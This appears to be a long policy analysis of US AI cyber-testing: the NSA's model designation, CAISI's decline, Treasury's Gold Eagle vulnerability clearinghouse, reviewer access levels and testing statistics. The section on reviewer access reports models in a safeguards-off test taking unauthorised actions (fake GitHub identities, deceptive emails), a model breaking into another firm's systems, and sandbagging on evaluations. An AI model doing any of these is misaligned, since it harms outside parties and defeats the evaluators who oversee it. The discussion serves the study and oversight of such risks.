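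Commerce officials also warned that intelligence agencies would scare companies away from voluntary testing and that foreign governments would see the tests as a weapon, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The evidence on companies is mixed. Five had signed up with the civilian office, and OpenAI later urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Yet one person familiar with the May talks said that industry officials had pushed for the intelligence community to lead. Companies may prefer whichever agency seems less likely to delay them. The warning about foreign governments is more persuasive, though mostly for countries outside America's close alliances. Britain's intelligence services have worked with the NSA for decades, but a country on which the NSA spies has little reason to accept its assessment of an American product. The agency's past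 influence on civilian encryption standards makes its assessments even harder for such a country to accept.

CAISI seemed to be losing ground even before the order. Three days after it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the announcement disappeared from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the link produced an error message and later redirected to CAISI's main page. The *Post* attributed the removal to sensitivity in the White House, and The Next Web reported that nobody told the staff the reason.

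The signed order did not create the proposed intelligence centre. But it reduced Commerce and NIST to advisers on the benchmark and gave them no role in designation, less than a month after CAISI had announced its new agreements. White House officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

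Commerce recovered some influence within days, but its testers at CAISI did not. Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed the letter that forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that this returned him to the centre of AI policy after he had been sidelined. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the withdrawal, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the results had little effect on the decision. Giving Commerce the final decision would therefore not by itself let CAISI's technical staff make it.

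### Staff and money

CAISI has a very small budget. Congress gave it $10 million out of $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to a letter from U.S. House members (2026). The think tank IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million, perhaps because it counts other funds, and estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan. Britain's equivalent has about eight times CAISI's $10 million. The spy agencies' chip request was $9 billion, or 900 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair because that money is mostly for using AI rather than reviewing it, but it suggests that the spy agencies can better afford to run large tests.

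CAISI may get more money. In a budget presentation, NIST (2026) requested an increase from $11 million to $28 million in 2027 so that CAISI can "lead U.S. testing" of commercial AI, including for cybersecurity. That goal is hard to reconcile with an order that gives the lead on cyber testing to three other agencies. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could say exactly how much CAISI would need, FedScoop reported. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment.

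CAISI has also had rapid turnover in its leadership, which more money would not fix. In April the administration removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. His replacement, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the director of NIST has filled in since. The office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials said the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to the White House (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). Some people hope these changes will bring CAISI more attention and funding, but they also make it harder to present CAISI as an independent alternative to the NSA.

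The NSA is in better shape. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the agency mostly escaped steep cuts, though it went through a "politically motivated purge of its leadership" in 2025. A photo caption in Miami Herald's *Exclusive-Top US spy agencies feud over turf, mission* shows that it still had an acting director in March 2026. General Joshua Rudd was director by late June. A new director can rely on experienced testers, but the order gives the decision to the director personally, so changes in leadership matter more than they would in an ordinary laboratory.

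CISA has lost the most, which weakens the main civilian voice in the designation process. The Brennan Center found that the administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. In June another senior official left for ONCD, setting off more reassignments (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*). CISA is now recruiting, and in November it had about 400 candidates going through hiring or clearance checks and planned at least 600 more hires (Sabin, 2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*). That should help with staff numbers, but the recruits will take years to match the experience of the people who left. The White House has also left CISA out of its public accounts of the Super Intelligence Force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its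 AI task force*).

### Advising and deciding

The case for seeking the NSA's advice is strong, and people who disagree about much else accept it. Uren thinks intelligence agencies should obviously help assess models but not control the process. A letter from Republican Senator Budd's office (2026) praises the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and asks the White House to let the agency and CAISI work together.

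The NSA is very well placed to measure how well a model can carry out intrusions. Deciding whether to make it a covered model also involves questions about the economy and public services, which the NSA has no special skill in answering. Suppose NSA testers find that Heron, the invented model from the previous section, can complete in two days an intrusion that would take four specialists three weeks. Whether Heron should be a covered model also depends on whether a similar model is already on sale, how many hospitals could use Heron to repair their systems, and what the label would cost its developer.

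Three reasonable arguments still favor letting the NSA's director decide. A civilian who cannot judge the secret evidence may just sign whatever the NSA recommends. One official can also act faster than a committee, which matters when the review lasts 30 days at most. And the label imposes no legal duties, so it might seem closer to a technical classification than to a ruling on a company's product.

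The last of these reasons is the weakest, since a developer could still lose customers because of the label. The first two show that the decision should go to someone with a clearance, technical staff and a deadline, but that person does not have to run the NSA. A Commerce official could read the agency's written assessment, hear from the developer and then decide. Commerce would need enough cleared experts to challenge the assessment, or the official's review would be a formality, and CAISI would struggle to provide them on its present budget. The case for giving the NSA the final decision therefore depends a good deal on the government's failure to build up the civilian alternative.

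Civilian influence over the decision has shrunk further since the order, which requires the NSA director to consult the national cyber director about a model. Sean Cairncross is leaving that post, and Jay Clayton, who heads the intelligence community as director of national intelligence, is now acting national cyber director. A senior official told Sabin that Clayton intends to stay only until the Senate confirms a successor. Trump has chosen Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, for the post.

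## Why give a finance ministry a role?

The June order gives the Treasury two separate jobs. Section 2(d) puts it in charge of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws and coordinates repairs. Under Section 3, it jointly leads the design of the classified benchmark for AI models. There is a reasonable case for giving the Treasury a part in Gold Eagle, because banks are obvious targets and the department already works with them on cyber defence. The case for its role in the benchmark is much weaker, because measuring how well a model hacks is a technical problem, and running sanctions or managing the public debt does little to prepare the department for it.

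### Banks and payment systems

Many attackers want money, which makes banks attractive targets, but on its own this is a weak reason to give a finance ministry a role. Criminals also extort money from hospitals, and that doesn't mean the Treasury should protect hospital software. Financial firms did suffer more data breaches than any other industry in 2025, for the second year in a row, according to figures that Senator Elizabeth Warren cites in a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that when Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican, asked why CISA was not leading the clearinghouse, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin replied that the biggest AI threats were "through financial gain".

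A better reason is that a failure at one bank can spread to others. If a large bank can't send payments, the firms waiting for its money may be unable to pay their own bills, even if their computers are working. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs Fedwire, which carries many of the largest payments. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that Fedwire carried more than 54 million transfers in the first quarter of 2026, worth over $283 trillion. A few private systems do similar work, but they couldn't handle all of these transfers if Fedwire went down.

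Banks also depend on the same suppliers. Warren quotes a Federal Reserve staff paper which found that nearly all major financial institutions share many of their critical cloud and cybersecurity services. An attacker who found one flaw in such a supplier might reach dozens of banks without breaking into each one separately.

According to Mueller's sources, banks' warnings about the payment systems were among the reasons Bessent sought a bigger role in AI policy. He now calls himself "one of the point people" on it. But the Federal Reserve runs Fedwire, so the danger to payments is at least as good a reason to involve the Federal Reserve as to involve the Treasury. The June order doesn't mention the Federal Reserve.

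The Treasury does have cybersecurity experience. Its Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection works with banks and industry groups to share warnings and respond to incidents. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury’s Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) reviewed 118 notices and reports that the cybersecurity office shared in 2023 and 2024, and judged the department's sharing adequate. The cybersecurity office also held monthly threat briefings and nominated 308 people for security clearances.

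This work is useful, but it differs from getting software repaired. A threat notice helps a bank recognise an attack. To get a flaw repaired, someone has to find the program's maintainers, convince them that the flaw is real and agree with them on when to make it public. The audit gives no evidence that the Treasury knows how to do this.

### The April warning

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest US banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Those summoned included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase,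 already one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners, could not attend.

Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, but Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him saying that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers.

Powell's presence mattered because the administration was fighting Anthropic in court. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and a warning from the Treasury alone might have looked like part of that dispute. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's attendance as a sign that the worry was about the whole financial system.

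None of the flaws Anthropic had described was specific to banks. The closest was a browser attack that would let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. The warning was still reasonable, since banks use the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else.

The Treasury soon asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Warren's letter. On 27 April it discussed cybersecurity with banks, insurers, technology companies and regulators at the third of four meetings in its *AI Innovation Series* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026). By the time Trump signed the June order, the department had spent two months bringing these groups together, which probably helps explain why it got the clearinghouse.

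### How a flaw moves through Gold Eagle

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with ONCD, the NSA and CISA. The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. The order, as published in the Federal Register, requires the clearinghouse to coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, find and confirm them, set priorities for repairs and help distribute patches.

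Suppose a security company's AI model finds a flaw in a small open-source program that many banks use to read payment messages. Anyone can reuse open-source code, so the flaw may also be in commercial products whose makers never listed the program as a component. In 2021, CISA and private companies took months to find and fix the software affected by one flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

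The security company sends a report to Gold Eagle, which K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes as a platform that gathers AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to an older system called VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment). A White House official told CyberScoop that closed models, including Mythos, would also search for flaws, so Gold Eagle wouldn't have to wait for outsiders to report them.

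Gold Eagle is then supposed to remove duplicate reports and confirm that the remaining flaws are real. If thirty companies run similar models on the same program, it may receive thirty reports of the same flaw, along with some reports of flaws that don't exist. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to write a patch before anyone publishes the flaw.

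Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE through its CERT Coordination Center, which has handled such cases since 1988. The centre and CISA already share a method for sorting flaws by urgency without numerical scores. Our payment flaw would presumably rank high, because many banks use the program and an attacker could do a lot of damage.

The maintainers then write the patch, perhaps with help. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* cites an official who said that a team of industry and government engineers would sort, prioritise and fix flaws. Their help could matter a great deal for a program that one volunteer maintains in their spare time.

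Finally, the patch has to reach the banks, and Gold Eagle has no power to make them install it. At the launch, its administrators were still building a way to send details to the affected organisations without leaks. This is hard because an attacker who gets a patch early can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

### Who runs it, and on what terms

The Treasury houses and manages Gold Eagle, but much of the underlying system belongs to others. CISA already used VINCE for its own disclosure programme, and in August the agency said it was helping to run the clearinghouse. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* describes Gold Eagle as working within VINCE. Gold Eagle seems to add mainly the initial AI sorting and a group of agencies to supervise it.

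Like MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded research centre. K&L Gates explains that such centres must avoid conflicts of interest and generally cannot compete with private companies, which makes them good places to keep sensitive reports. But the institute must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Defense Department, so a company that thinks it is confiding in a university has reason to ask what the department can see.

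It is unclear who else takes part. The White House's launch statement (2026) credits open-source partners and American infrastructure companies, but SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* notes that the open-source organisations were unnamed.

The terms were just as unclear two weeks after the launch. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify how long participants must keep a flaw secret, whether a software company may warn its customers in the meantime, or whether anyone has to write or install a patch. Participation is voluntary, so a company could presumably refuse terms it disliked once it learned what they were.

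The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may protect companies that report flaws. It shields those that meet its conditions from some lawsuits and exempts their reports from public-records requests. K&L Gates warns against assuming that a report sent to a university-run platform counts as sharing with the government under the act. The act also needs repeated renewal. It lapsed in September 2025, and when Gold Eagle started, it was valid only until 30 September 2026. An official told The Record that without another renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

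### What has it achieved?

There is little public evidence of Gold Eagle's results. The White House said at the launch that the programme had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but did not say how many had been reported or repaired. In mid-August, the most detailed outside assessment, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), found that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create.

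The experts in that article disagree about which parts are worth doing. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thinks a clearinghouse could be valuable if it confirms flaws, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. She is less hopeful about coordinating the searches, since researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard believes companies have become much better at separating real flaws from AI nonsense, so they need less help with checking. He sees a stronger case for the government telling people about a flaw and what to do about it.

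Alex Stamos of Corridor, which sells AI coding security, sees no need for the government to step in. He has a commercial interest, as does Lorenc, whose company started its own coordination project. But private projects exist, including one from IBM and Red Hat and another from the Linux Foundation, and most people who find a flaw will probably still go straight to the maintainer. Gold Eagle looks most useful for the few flaws that affect many organisations at once, like the one in our payment program.

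Speed would be a good test of Gold Eagle. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If Gold Eagle published the time from report to patch for its own cases, outsiders could see whether it was reducing that gap. Moussouris wants the government to record a baseline now, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

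### Expertise and money

The Brennan Center argues that the order seems to use the Treasury to fill a gap in leadership after the deep cuts at CISA. The center accepts that the Treasury knows the threats to banks, but thinks the department lacks the expertise to lead the whole government's response to AI risks. Moussouris objects more narrowly that finding and fixing flaws depends on trust, which researchers and software companies have built with CERT and CISA over decades. The Treasury has neither those relationships nor a mission to coordinate repairs.

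It is also unclear who will pay for the clearinghouse. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had made no specific request for 2027 funding for it. The White House said Gold Eagle would use existing resources, but Moussouris thinks the CERT Coordination Center has too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. A long queue would be dangerous because every report in it would describe a real flaw that nobody had fixed.

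The funding gap may be partly due to timing, since agencies prepare their budget requests months ahead and the order came only in June. Even if that explains the missing request, there is still no funding for analysts.

The best reply to doubts about the Treasury's expertise is that CISA and Carnegie Mellon can do the technical work, while the Treasury contributes its access to bank executives and a secretary who has the president's attention. Bessent told the Senate Finance Committee that he had brought together the leaders of the AI companies and the biggest banks. He also said that banks had the strongest cybersecurity departments and that other industries could learn from them. If the main difficulty is persuading busy companies to cooperate, an influential secretary may achieve more than a weakened CISA.

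I find this fairly convincing for banks but much less so for a rural water company, which has little reason to deal with the Treasury about its software.

 The reply also fails for the benchmark, because access to bank executives doesn't help anyone write a good hacking test.

The Treasury helps to lead the design of the benchmark, which is the part of the review where it has the least to add. It could still help the designers choose realistic targets, because it knows which payment systems have no substitute and could find out how long a large bank can stay offline before other banks get into trouble. That knowledge would be more useful in deciding whether to cover a particular model, but the Treasury has no named role in that decision.

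### Growth and caution

The Treasury wants the economy to grow, and it wants banks to adopt AI quickly. Bessent told a New York audience that his task was to optimise "a very difficult calculus" between innovation and safety while keeping the American lead over China. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026), Christina Skinner, a senior official, argues that old rules can make financial firms reluctant to innovate, and that this reluctance can threaten financial stability. She has a point, because if a bank's lawyers take six months to approve a tool that finds flaws, attackers may find the flaws first.

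Warren thinks the department has gone too far in the other direction. Her main example is a rule that two bank regulators proposed in October 2025. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is part of the Treasury. Under the proposal, examiners could act against an "unsafe or unsound" practice only if material financial harm from it was likely, rather than merely possible. Poor cybersecurity can qualify, but it is hard to show that harm is likely from a flaw that nobody has exploited yet.

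Warren has long opposed bank deregulation, and she argues one side in her letter. Still, her objection to the wording seems right. Regulators usually judge how likely an attack is from past attacks, which are a poor guide once a model makes exploits much easier to write. The Treasury could end up asking banks to repair their software faster while examiners lose some of their power to insist on it.

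### Calming markets

A finance minister also has to be careful about frightening people. If Bessent announced that a new model could break into a particular bank, customers might withdraw their money before anyone attacked it. In Fox News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks*, he said people should be concerned about such attacks, but called the April meeting "less dramatic" than it had seemed. Both statements may be true, but outsiders can't tell whether a reassuring statement from the Treasury reflects its test results or a wish to prevent panic.

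### Sanctions and financial intelligence

The Treasury's enforcement work creates a different conflict. The department freezes the assets of people and companies under sanctions, and its intelligence office tries to trace their money. A flaw in a foreign bank's software might help the office do this, so some officials could prefer a slow repair. If American banks used the same software, they would remain exposed until it was fixed. The government has a separate procedure for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret, and there is no public evidence that anyone has delayed a Gold Eagle patch for this reason. Still, a clearinghouse with no intelligence or sanctions work would not have this incentive to delay.

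Banks have their own reason to hesitate before reporting a flaw to Gold Eagle, since the report may reveal a weakness in their systems to the department that contains their regulator. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that this could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. K&L Gates points to a possible remedy, the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which limits how regulators can use the reports it accepts. The Treasury could also promise in writing to keep Gold Eagle's reports away from bank examiners. Without a clear promise, some banks will probably fix the flaw in their own systems without reporting it.

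They may also doubt that the Treasury can protect secrets. In November 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, took systems offline after a hack. FinCEN had not disclosed what information the attackers might have reached (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*). Earlier that year, government auditors found that the Treasury had not fully applied important security protocols to Department of Government Efficiency staff who examined the federal payroll system (McLoone, 2026, *Treasury Didn't Protect Data During DOGE Reviews, GAO Says*).

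Both cases show that the department in charge has had trouble protecting sensitive data. Neither involved VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon runs, so they aren't evidence that Gold Eagle's reports are unsafe. Moussouris worries that an attacker who broke into the database could find unpatched flaws from many companies "all in one place".

### Trading on a secret flaw

Suppose Gold Eagle learns of a serious flaw in software from Calder, an invented company that supplies forty banks. Calder's shares would probably fall if the news got out, so an official could profit by selling them first. Advance knowledge of an AI model could be valuable in the same way. If government testers found that Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, could break into common banking software, an official might buy shares in a cybersecurity company before the finding became public.

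Several US laws forbid this. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that insider-trading law applies to federal employees and bars them from using nonpublic information from their jobs for private profit. It also requires senior officials to report most stock trades within 45 days. A criminal conflict-of-interest law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for them to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority. These laws cover information about a software flaw just as they cover information about a merger, though investigators may struggle to show why someone sold shares on a particular day.

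The rules for people outside government depend more on what they have agreed to. Trading on secret information is usually illegal if it breaches a duty of trust, and a promise of confidentiality can create that duty. Gold Eagle's unpublished terms are therefore important. The order lists conditions for handling unreleased models, but none for handling the flaws that pass through the clearinghouse.

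Insider-trading law also covers only some uses of a secret. A bank that learned a rival depended on Calder might stop lending to the rival overnight, or delay sending it payments. That could be sensible for the bank and might break no securities law, but if ten banks did it at once, the rival could run out of cash without anyone attacking it.

The April meeting carried less of this risk because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview the same day. A future warning might concern a model the public has never heard of, and the choice of which banks to invite would then matter much more. Officials could limit this risk by giving details only to banks' security staff, and only once a patch is ready. But if a patch will take weeks, banks may need an earlier warning so they can disconnect the vulnerable system, and some of the people who approve that decision will also be responsible for the bank's money.

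## What must reviewers be able to see?

Some reviewers can only send a model questions and read its answers, which researchers call black-box access. Others can retrain the model or look inside it while it runs. Deeper access usually makes a test more accurate, but it would also make a leak more harmful.

In 2024 researchers were debating whether black-box access was enough. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that it was not, partly because it is unreliable for finding hidden behaviours. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended it as the minimum an auditor should have, since it gives direct evidence of how the real system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Both can be right, because a minimum may still be too little for some purposes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) set out what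 each kind of access is good for and what could go wrong with it in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

### From ordinary queries to the weights

A reviewer who uses ordinary queries sees what a customer would get. This is useful for checking the public version but is a poor way to measure hacking skill, because the model may refuse the task and query limits may leave too few results. A leak at this level of access would do the least harm. It might reveal that an unreleased model exists and roughly how good it is.

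Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, which show what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The developer can either provide a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse, or switch off the separate programs that screen requests and answers. A criminal who stole a login to a helpful-only model could use it for hacking without being refused.

Such a model can also do harm without being stolen. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access on and important cyber safeguards off. Nolan reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. Soon afterwards, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 had broken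 into another firm's systems after a testing company, Irregular, set up an evaluation wrongly and gave the model internet access. A secure test site therefore has to contain the model as well as protect it from theft.

The next level is the model's written reasoning, the notes that many models produce before they answer. These notes can help explain why a model failed, for example whether it got stuck while writing an exploit or could have continued but decided not to. Charnock and colleagues count access to them as black-box access because the notes are still text that the model produces. But a competitor could use the notes to train a rival model, and notes from a successful attack may amount to instructions for repeating it.

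A reviewer who is allowed to fine-tune a model, or train it further on chosen examples, can test how much skill a determined person could bring out of it. This matters most when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves, or when someone might steal it. A leak would do more harm at this level of access, because the reviewer's training examples may show how to remove the model's safeguards. Developers sometimes also provide log-probabilities at this level, which are the model's estimates of how likely each next word is. These can give a reviewer a steadier measurement from fewer tests, but an expert can also use them to work out the model's size and some of its design.

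Internal test results can show whether the developer found a danger that the reviewers missed, and training records can show whether the model saw the test tasks during training. A developer can disclose very little of this. OpenAI once told the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, without showing METR those results. At the other extreme, a reviewer might read every internal report and transcript. But leaked training records could help competitors copy the developer's methods, and leaked transcripts could give attackers a list of tricks that work.

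The last level is full access to the weights. It lets a reviewer watch the model's internal activity and perhaps find hidden behaviour that never shows up in its answers, such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. But a thief who took the weights could run the model indefinitely, and the developer could not stop them. Charnock and colleagues found that no outside evaluator had yet tried full access on a closed model, so most of the evidence for its value comes from open models.

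A reviewer can study the inside of a model without holding a copy. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the reviewer send commands to them, or invite the reviewer to its offices. "Access to the weights" can mean this kind of access or possession of a copy, and this kind is much safer for the developer.

### What each job requires

The agencies in the June order have different jobs, so there is no reason for all of them to get the same access.

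| Job | What it requires | What it can usually do without |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring hacking skill | A version with few safeguards, good tools, the written reasoning | Detailed training records, its own copy of the weights |
| Advising on whether a model is covered | Scores, margins of error, a description of the test | The model |
| Coordinating repairs | Reports of flaws, with enough detail to reproduce them | The model, unless it also searches for flaws |
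| Defending a bank or utility | The model, with safeguards that allow defensive work | The government's test results |

The NSA's testers have the strongest claim to deep access. To find out how well a model hacks, they need its most capable version and the tools a skilled attacker would have. They might also want to inspect the model's internals if they suspected sandbagging, but that is a reason to ask for more access in a particular case, not to demand the weights every time.

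The Treasury-led clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, needs to see much less. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* explains that anyone can report a flaw anonymously through VINCE, the older reporting system that Gold Eagle uses. A maintainer needs to know which program has the flaw and how to trigger it, but not which model found it. A developer could therefore report flaws found by an unreleased model without revealing that the model exists.

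The order also asks the clearinghouse to discover flaws, which does require a model. A model already on sale may be good enough, and if it isn't, the developer can run the search and send in the results. The Treasury therefore doesn't need a copy of an unreleased model for any part of its job.

### A model close to the threshold

Even a reviewer with perfect access can get the wrong answer by chance. Suppose the NSA sets the threshold at a 45% success rate on a certain kind of hacking task. Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, has a true success rate of 40%, meaning it would solve 40% of all possible tasks of this kind. The reviewer should therefore find that it falls below the threshold.

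The testers can't give Heron every possible task, so they choose 50 and let it try each one once. Heron will solve 20 on average. To reach 45% it needs 23, because 22 out of 50 is only 44%. If the tasks are independent, so that success on one doesn't affect the chance of success on another, the probability of solving exactly *k* of them is

C(50, *k*) × 0.4^*k* × 0.6^(50 − *k*)

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of 50. Adding up this formula for every *k* from 23 to 50 gives 0.234. Heron will cross the threshold by luck nearly one time in four.

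A bell-curve approximation is quicker and gives almost the same answer. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is the square root of 50 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 3.46 tasks. The halfway point between 22 and 23 successes is 2.5 tasks above the average, or 0.72 standard deviations, and about 24% of the area under a bell curve lies above that point.

| | 50 tasks | 200 tasks |
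|---|---|---|
| Average number solved | 20 | 80 |
| Number needed to reach 45% | 23 | 90 |
| Standard deviation | 3.46 | 6.93 |
| Chance of crossing by luck | 23.4% | 8.6% |

With 200 tasks, Heron would have to score ten above its average, instead of three, to cause a false alarm. The standard deviation only doubles, so the chance of a false alarm falls to about 9%. To get it down to 1%, the testers would need roughly 540 tasks.

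A dangerous model can also score below the threshold by chance. If Heron's true rate were 50%, which is above the threshold, a test with 50 tasks would still score it below the threshold 24% of the time. With 200 tasks, this would happen about 7% of the time.

These figures are probably optimistic, because real tasks are rarely independent. If ten tasks involve the same web server, a model that understands the server may solve all ten, and one that doesn't may solve none. The test then provides less information than 50 independent tasks would. Running the same 50 tasks again doesn't fully solve the problem. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Repeated runs can measure the first very precisely, but the NSA presumably cares about the second, since real attackers won't limit themselves to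 its 50 tasks.

The usual formulas for margins of error, which are based on the bell curve, also usually make the margin too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed in *Position*. For example, if a model solves all 50 tasks in a test, the standard formula gives a margin of error of zero, although a model with a true success rate of 94% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. *Position* recommends better methods that are easy to use, but few testers seem to have settled on one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found virtually no guidance on which methods to use with fewer than 100 items.

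A model may well get a perfect score. One of AISI's cyber test suites includes tasks that would take a person up to 12 hours. In May 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved nearly all of the longest ones, so it could no longer tell how much harder the tasks would have to be before the models failed. The NSA will have the same problem unless it keeps writing harder tasks, and every new secret task takes an expert's time.

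A sensible procedure would treat close results differently from clear ones. If the margin of error includes the threshold, the testers could give the model a fresh set of tasks before the NSA director decides. The NSA could publish this rule without revealing any of the tasks, and a developer in Northmoor's position would at least know that a single chance result could not decide the outcome.

### Why weak prompting can hide a skill

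The calculation assumed that the testers got Heron to perform as well as it can. If testers give it vague instructions or stop it early, it may fail at tasks that a patient attacker could get it to finish.

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI gives the illustration of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million.

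That gain matters a great deal near a threshold. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. An increase from 2 million to 50 million tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so on the institute's illustrative figures each doubling adds about five percentage points. Heron's true rate was five points below the threshold. If that rate came from a test with a small budget, doubling the budget could put Heron over the threshold.

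The same thing happens when testers measure the length of task a model can handle. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated how long a cyber task could be, in hours of skilled human work, before the best models' success rate fell below 80%. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If the NSA set its threshold at an eight-hour task, the same model would fall well below or well above it depending on the token budget the testers chose.

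More tokens don't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly used up its token budget on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, but a much larger budget would barely have raised its score, apparently because the model was making no progress. AISI also found that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, which may explain part of the difference. Testers can try several budgets and stop when the score levels off. If the score is still rising when they stop, it is only a lower limit on the model's skill.

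Scores can be too high as well. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a Cybench test in which models found published solutions online that included the exact answers. It also describes a score that was too low because the benchmark's instruction to hold back when unsure conflicted with the harness's encouragement to give as much information as possible. The final score shows neither problem, so reviewers need the full log of what the model did. But for a developer, those logs are among the most sensitive things a test produces, since they can contain working attacks and the model's reasoning.

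### What fits into 30 days

A 30-day period contains 20 to 22 weekdays, sometimes including a public holiday. That length is close to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had much less time, one week with each model.

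They argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, because there isn't time to design new tests, build a harness for the model or repeat failed runs. The full 30 days allows some of this, but only if the NSA has its tasks and tools ready on the first day. Losing a week to installing the model on a secure network would again limit testers mostly to the obvious problems. The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary system could leave gaps, for example if a review is too short to identify the risks.

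Expert time is scarcer than money, because someone has to read the logs, find out why a run failed and decide whether to try again. At AISI's budget of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10. Ten attempts at each of 200 tasks would therefore cost about $20,000, which is very little for an agency of the NSA's size.

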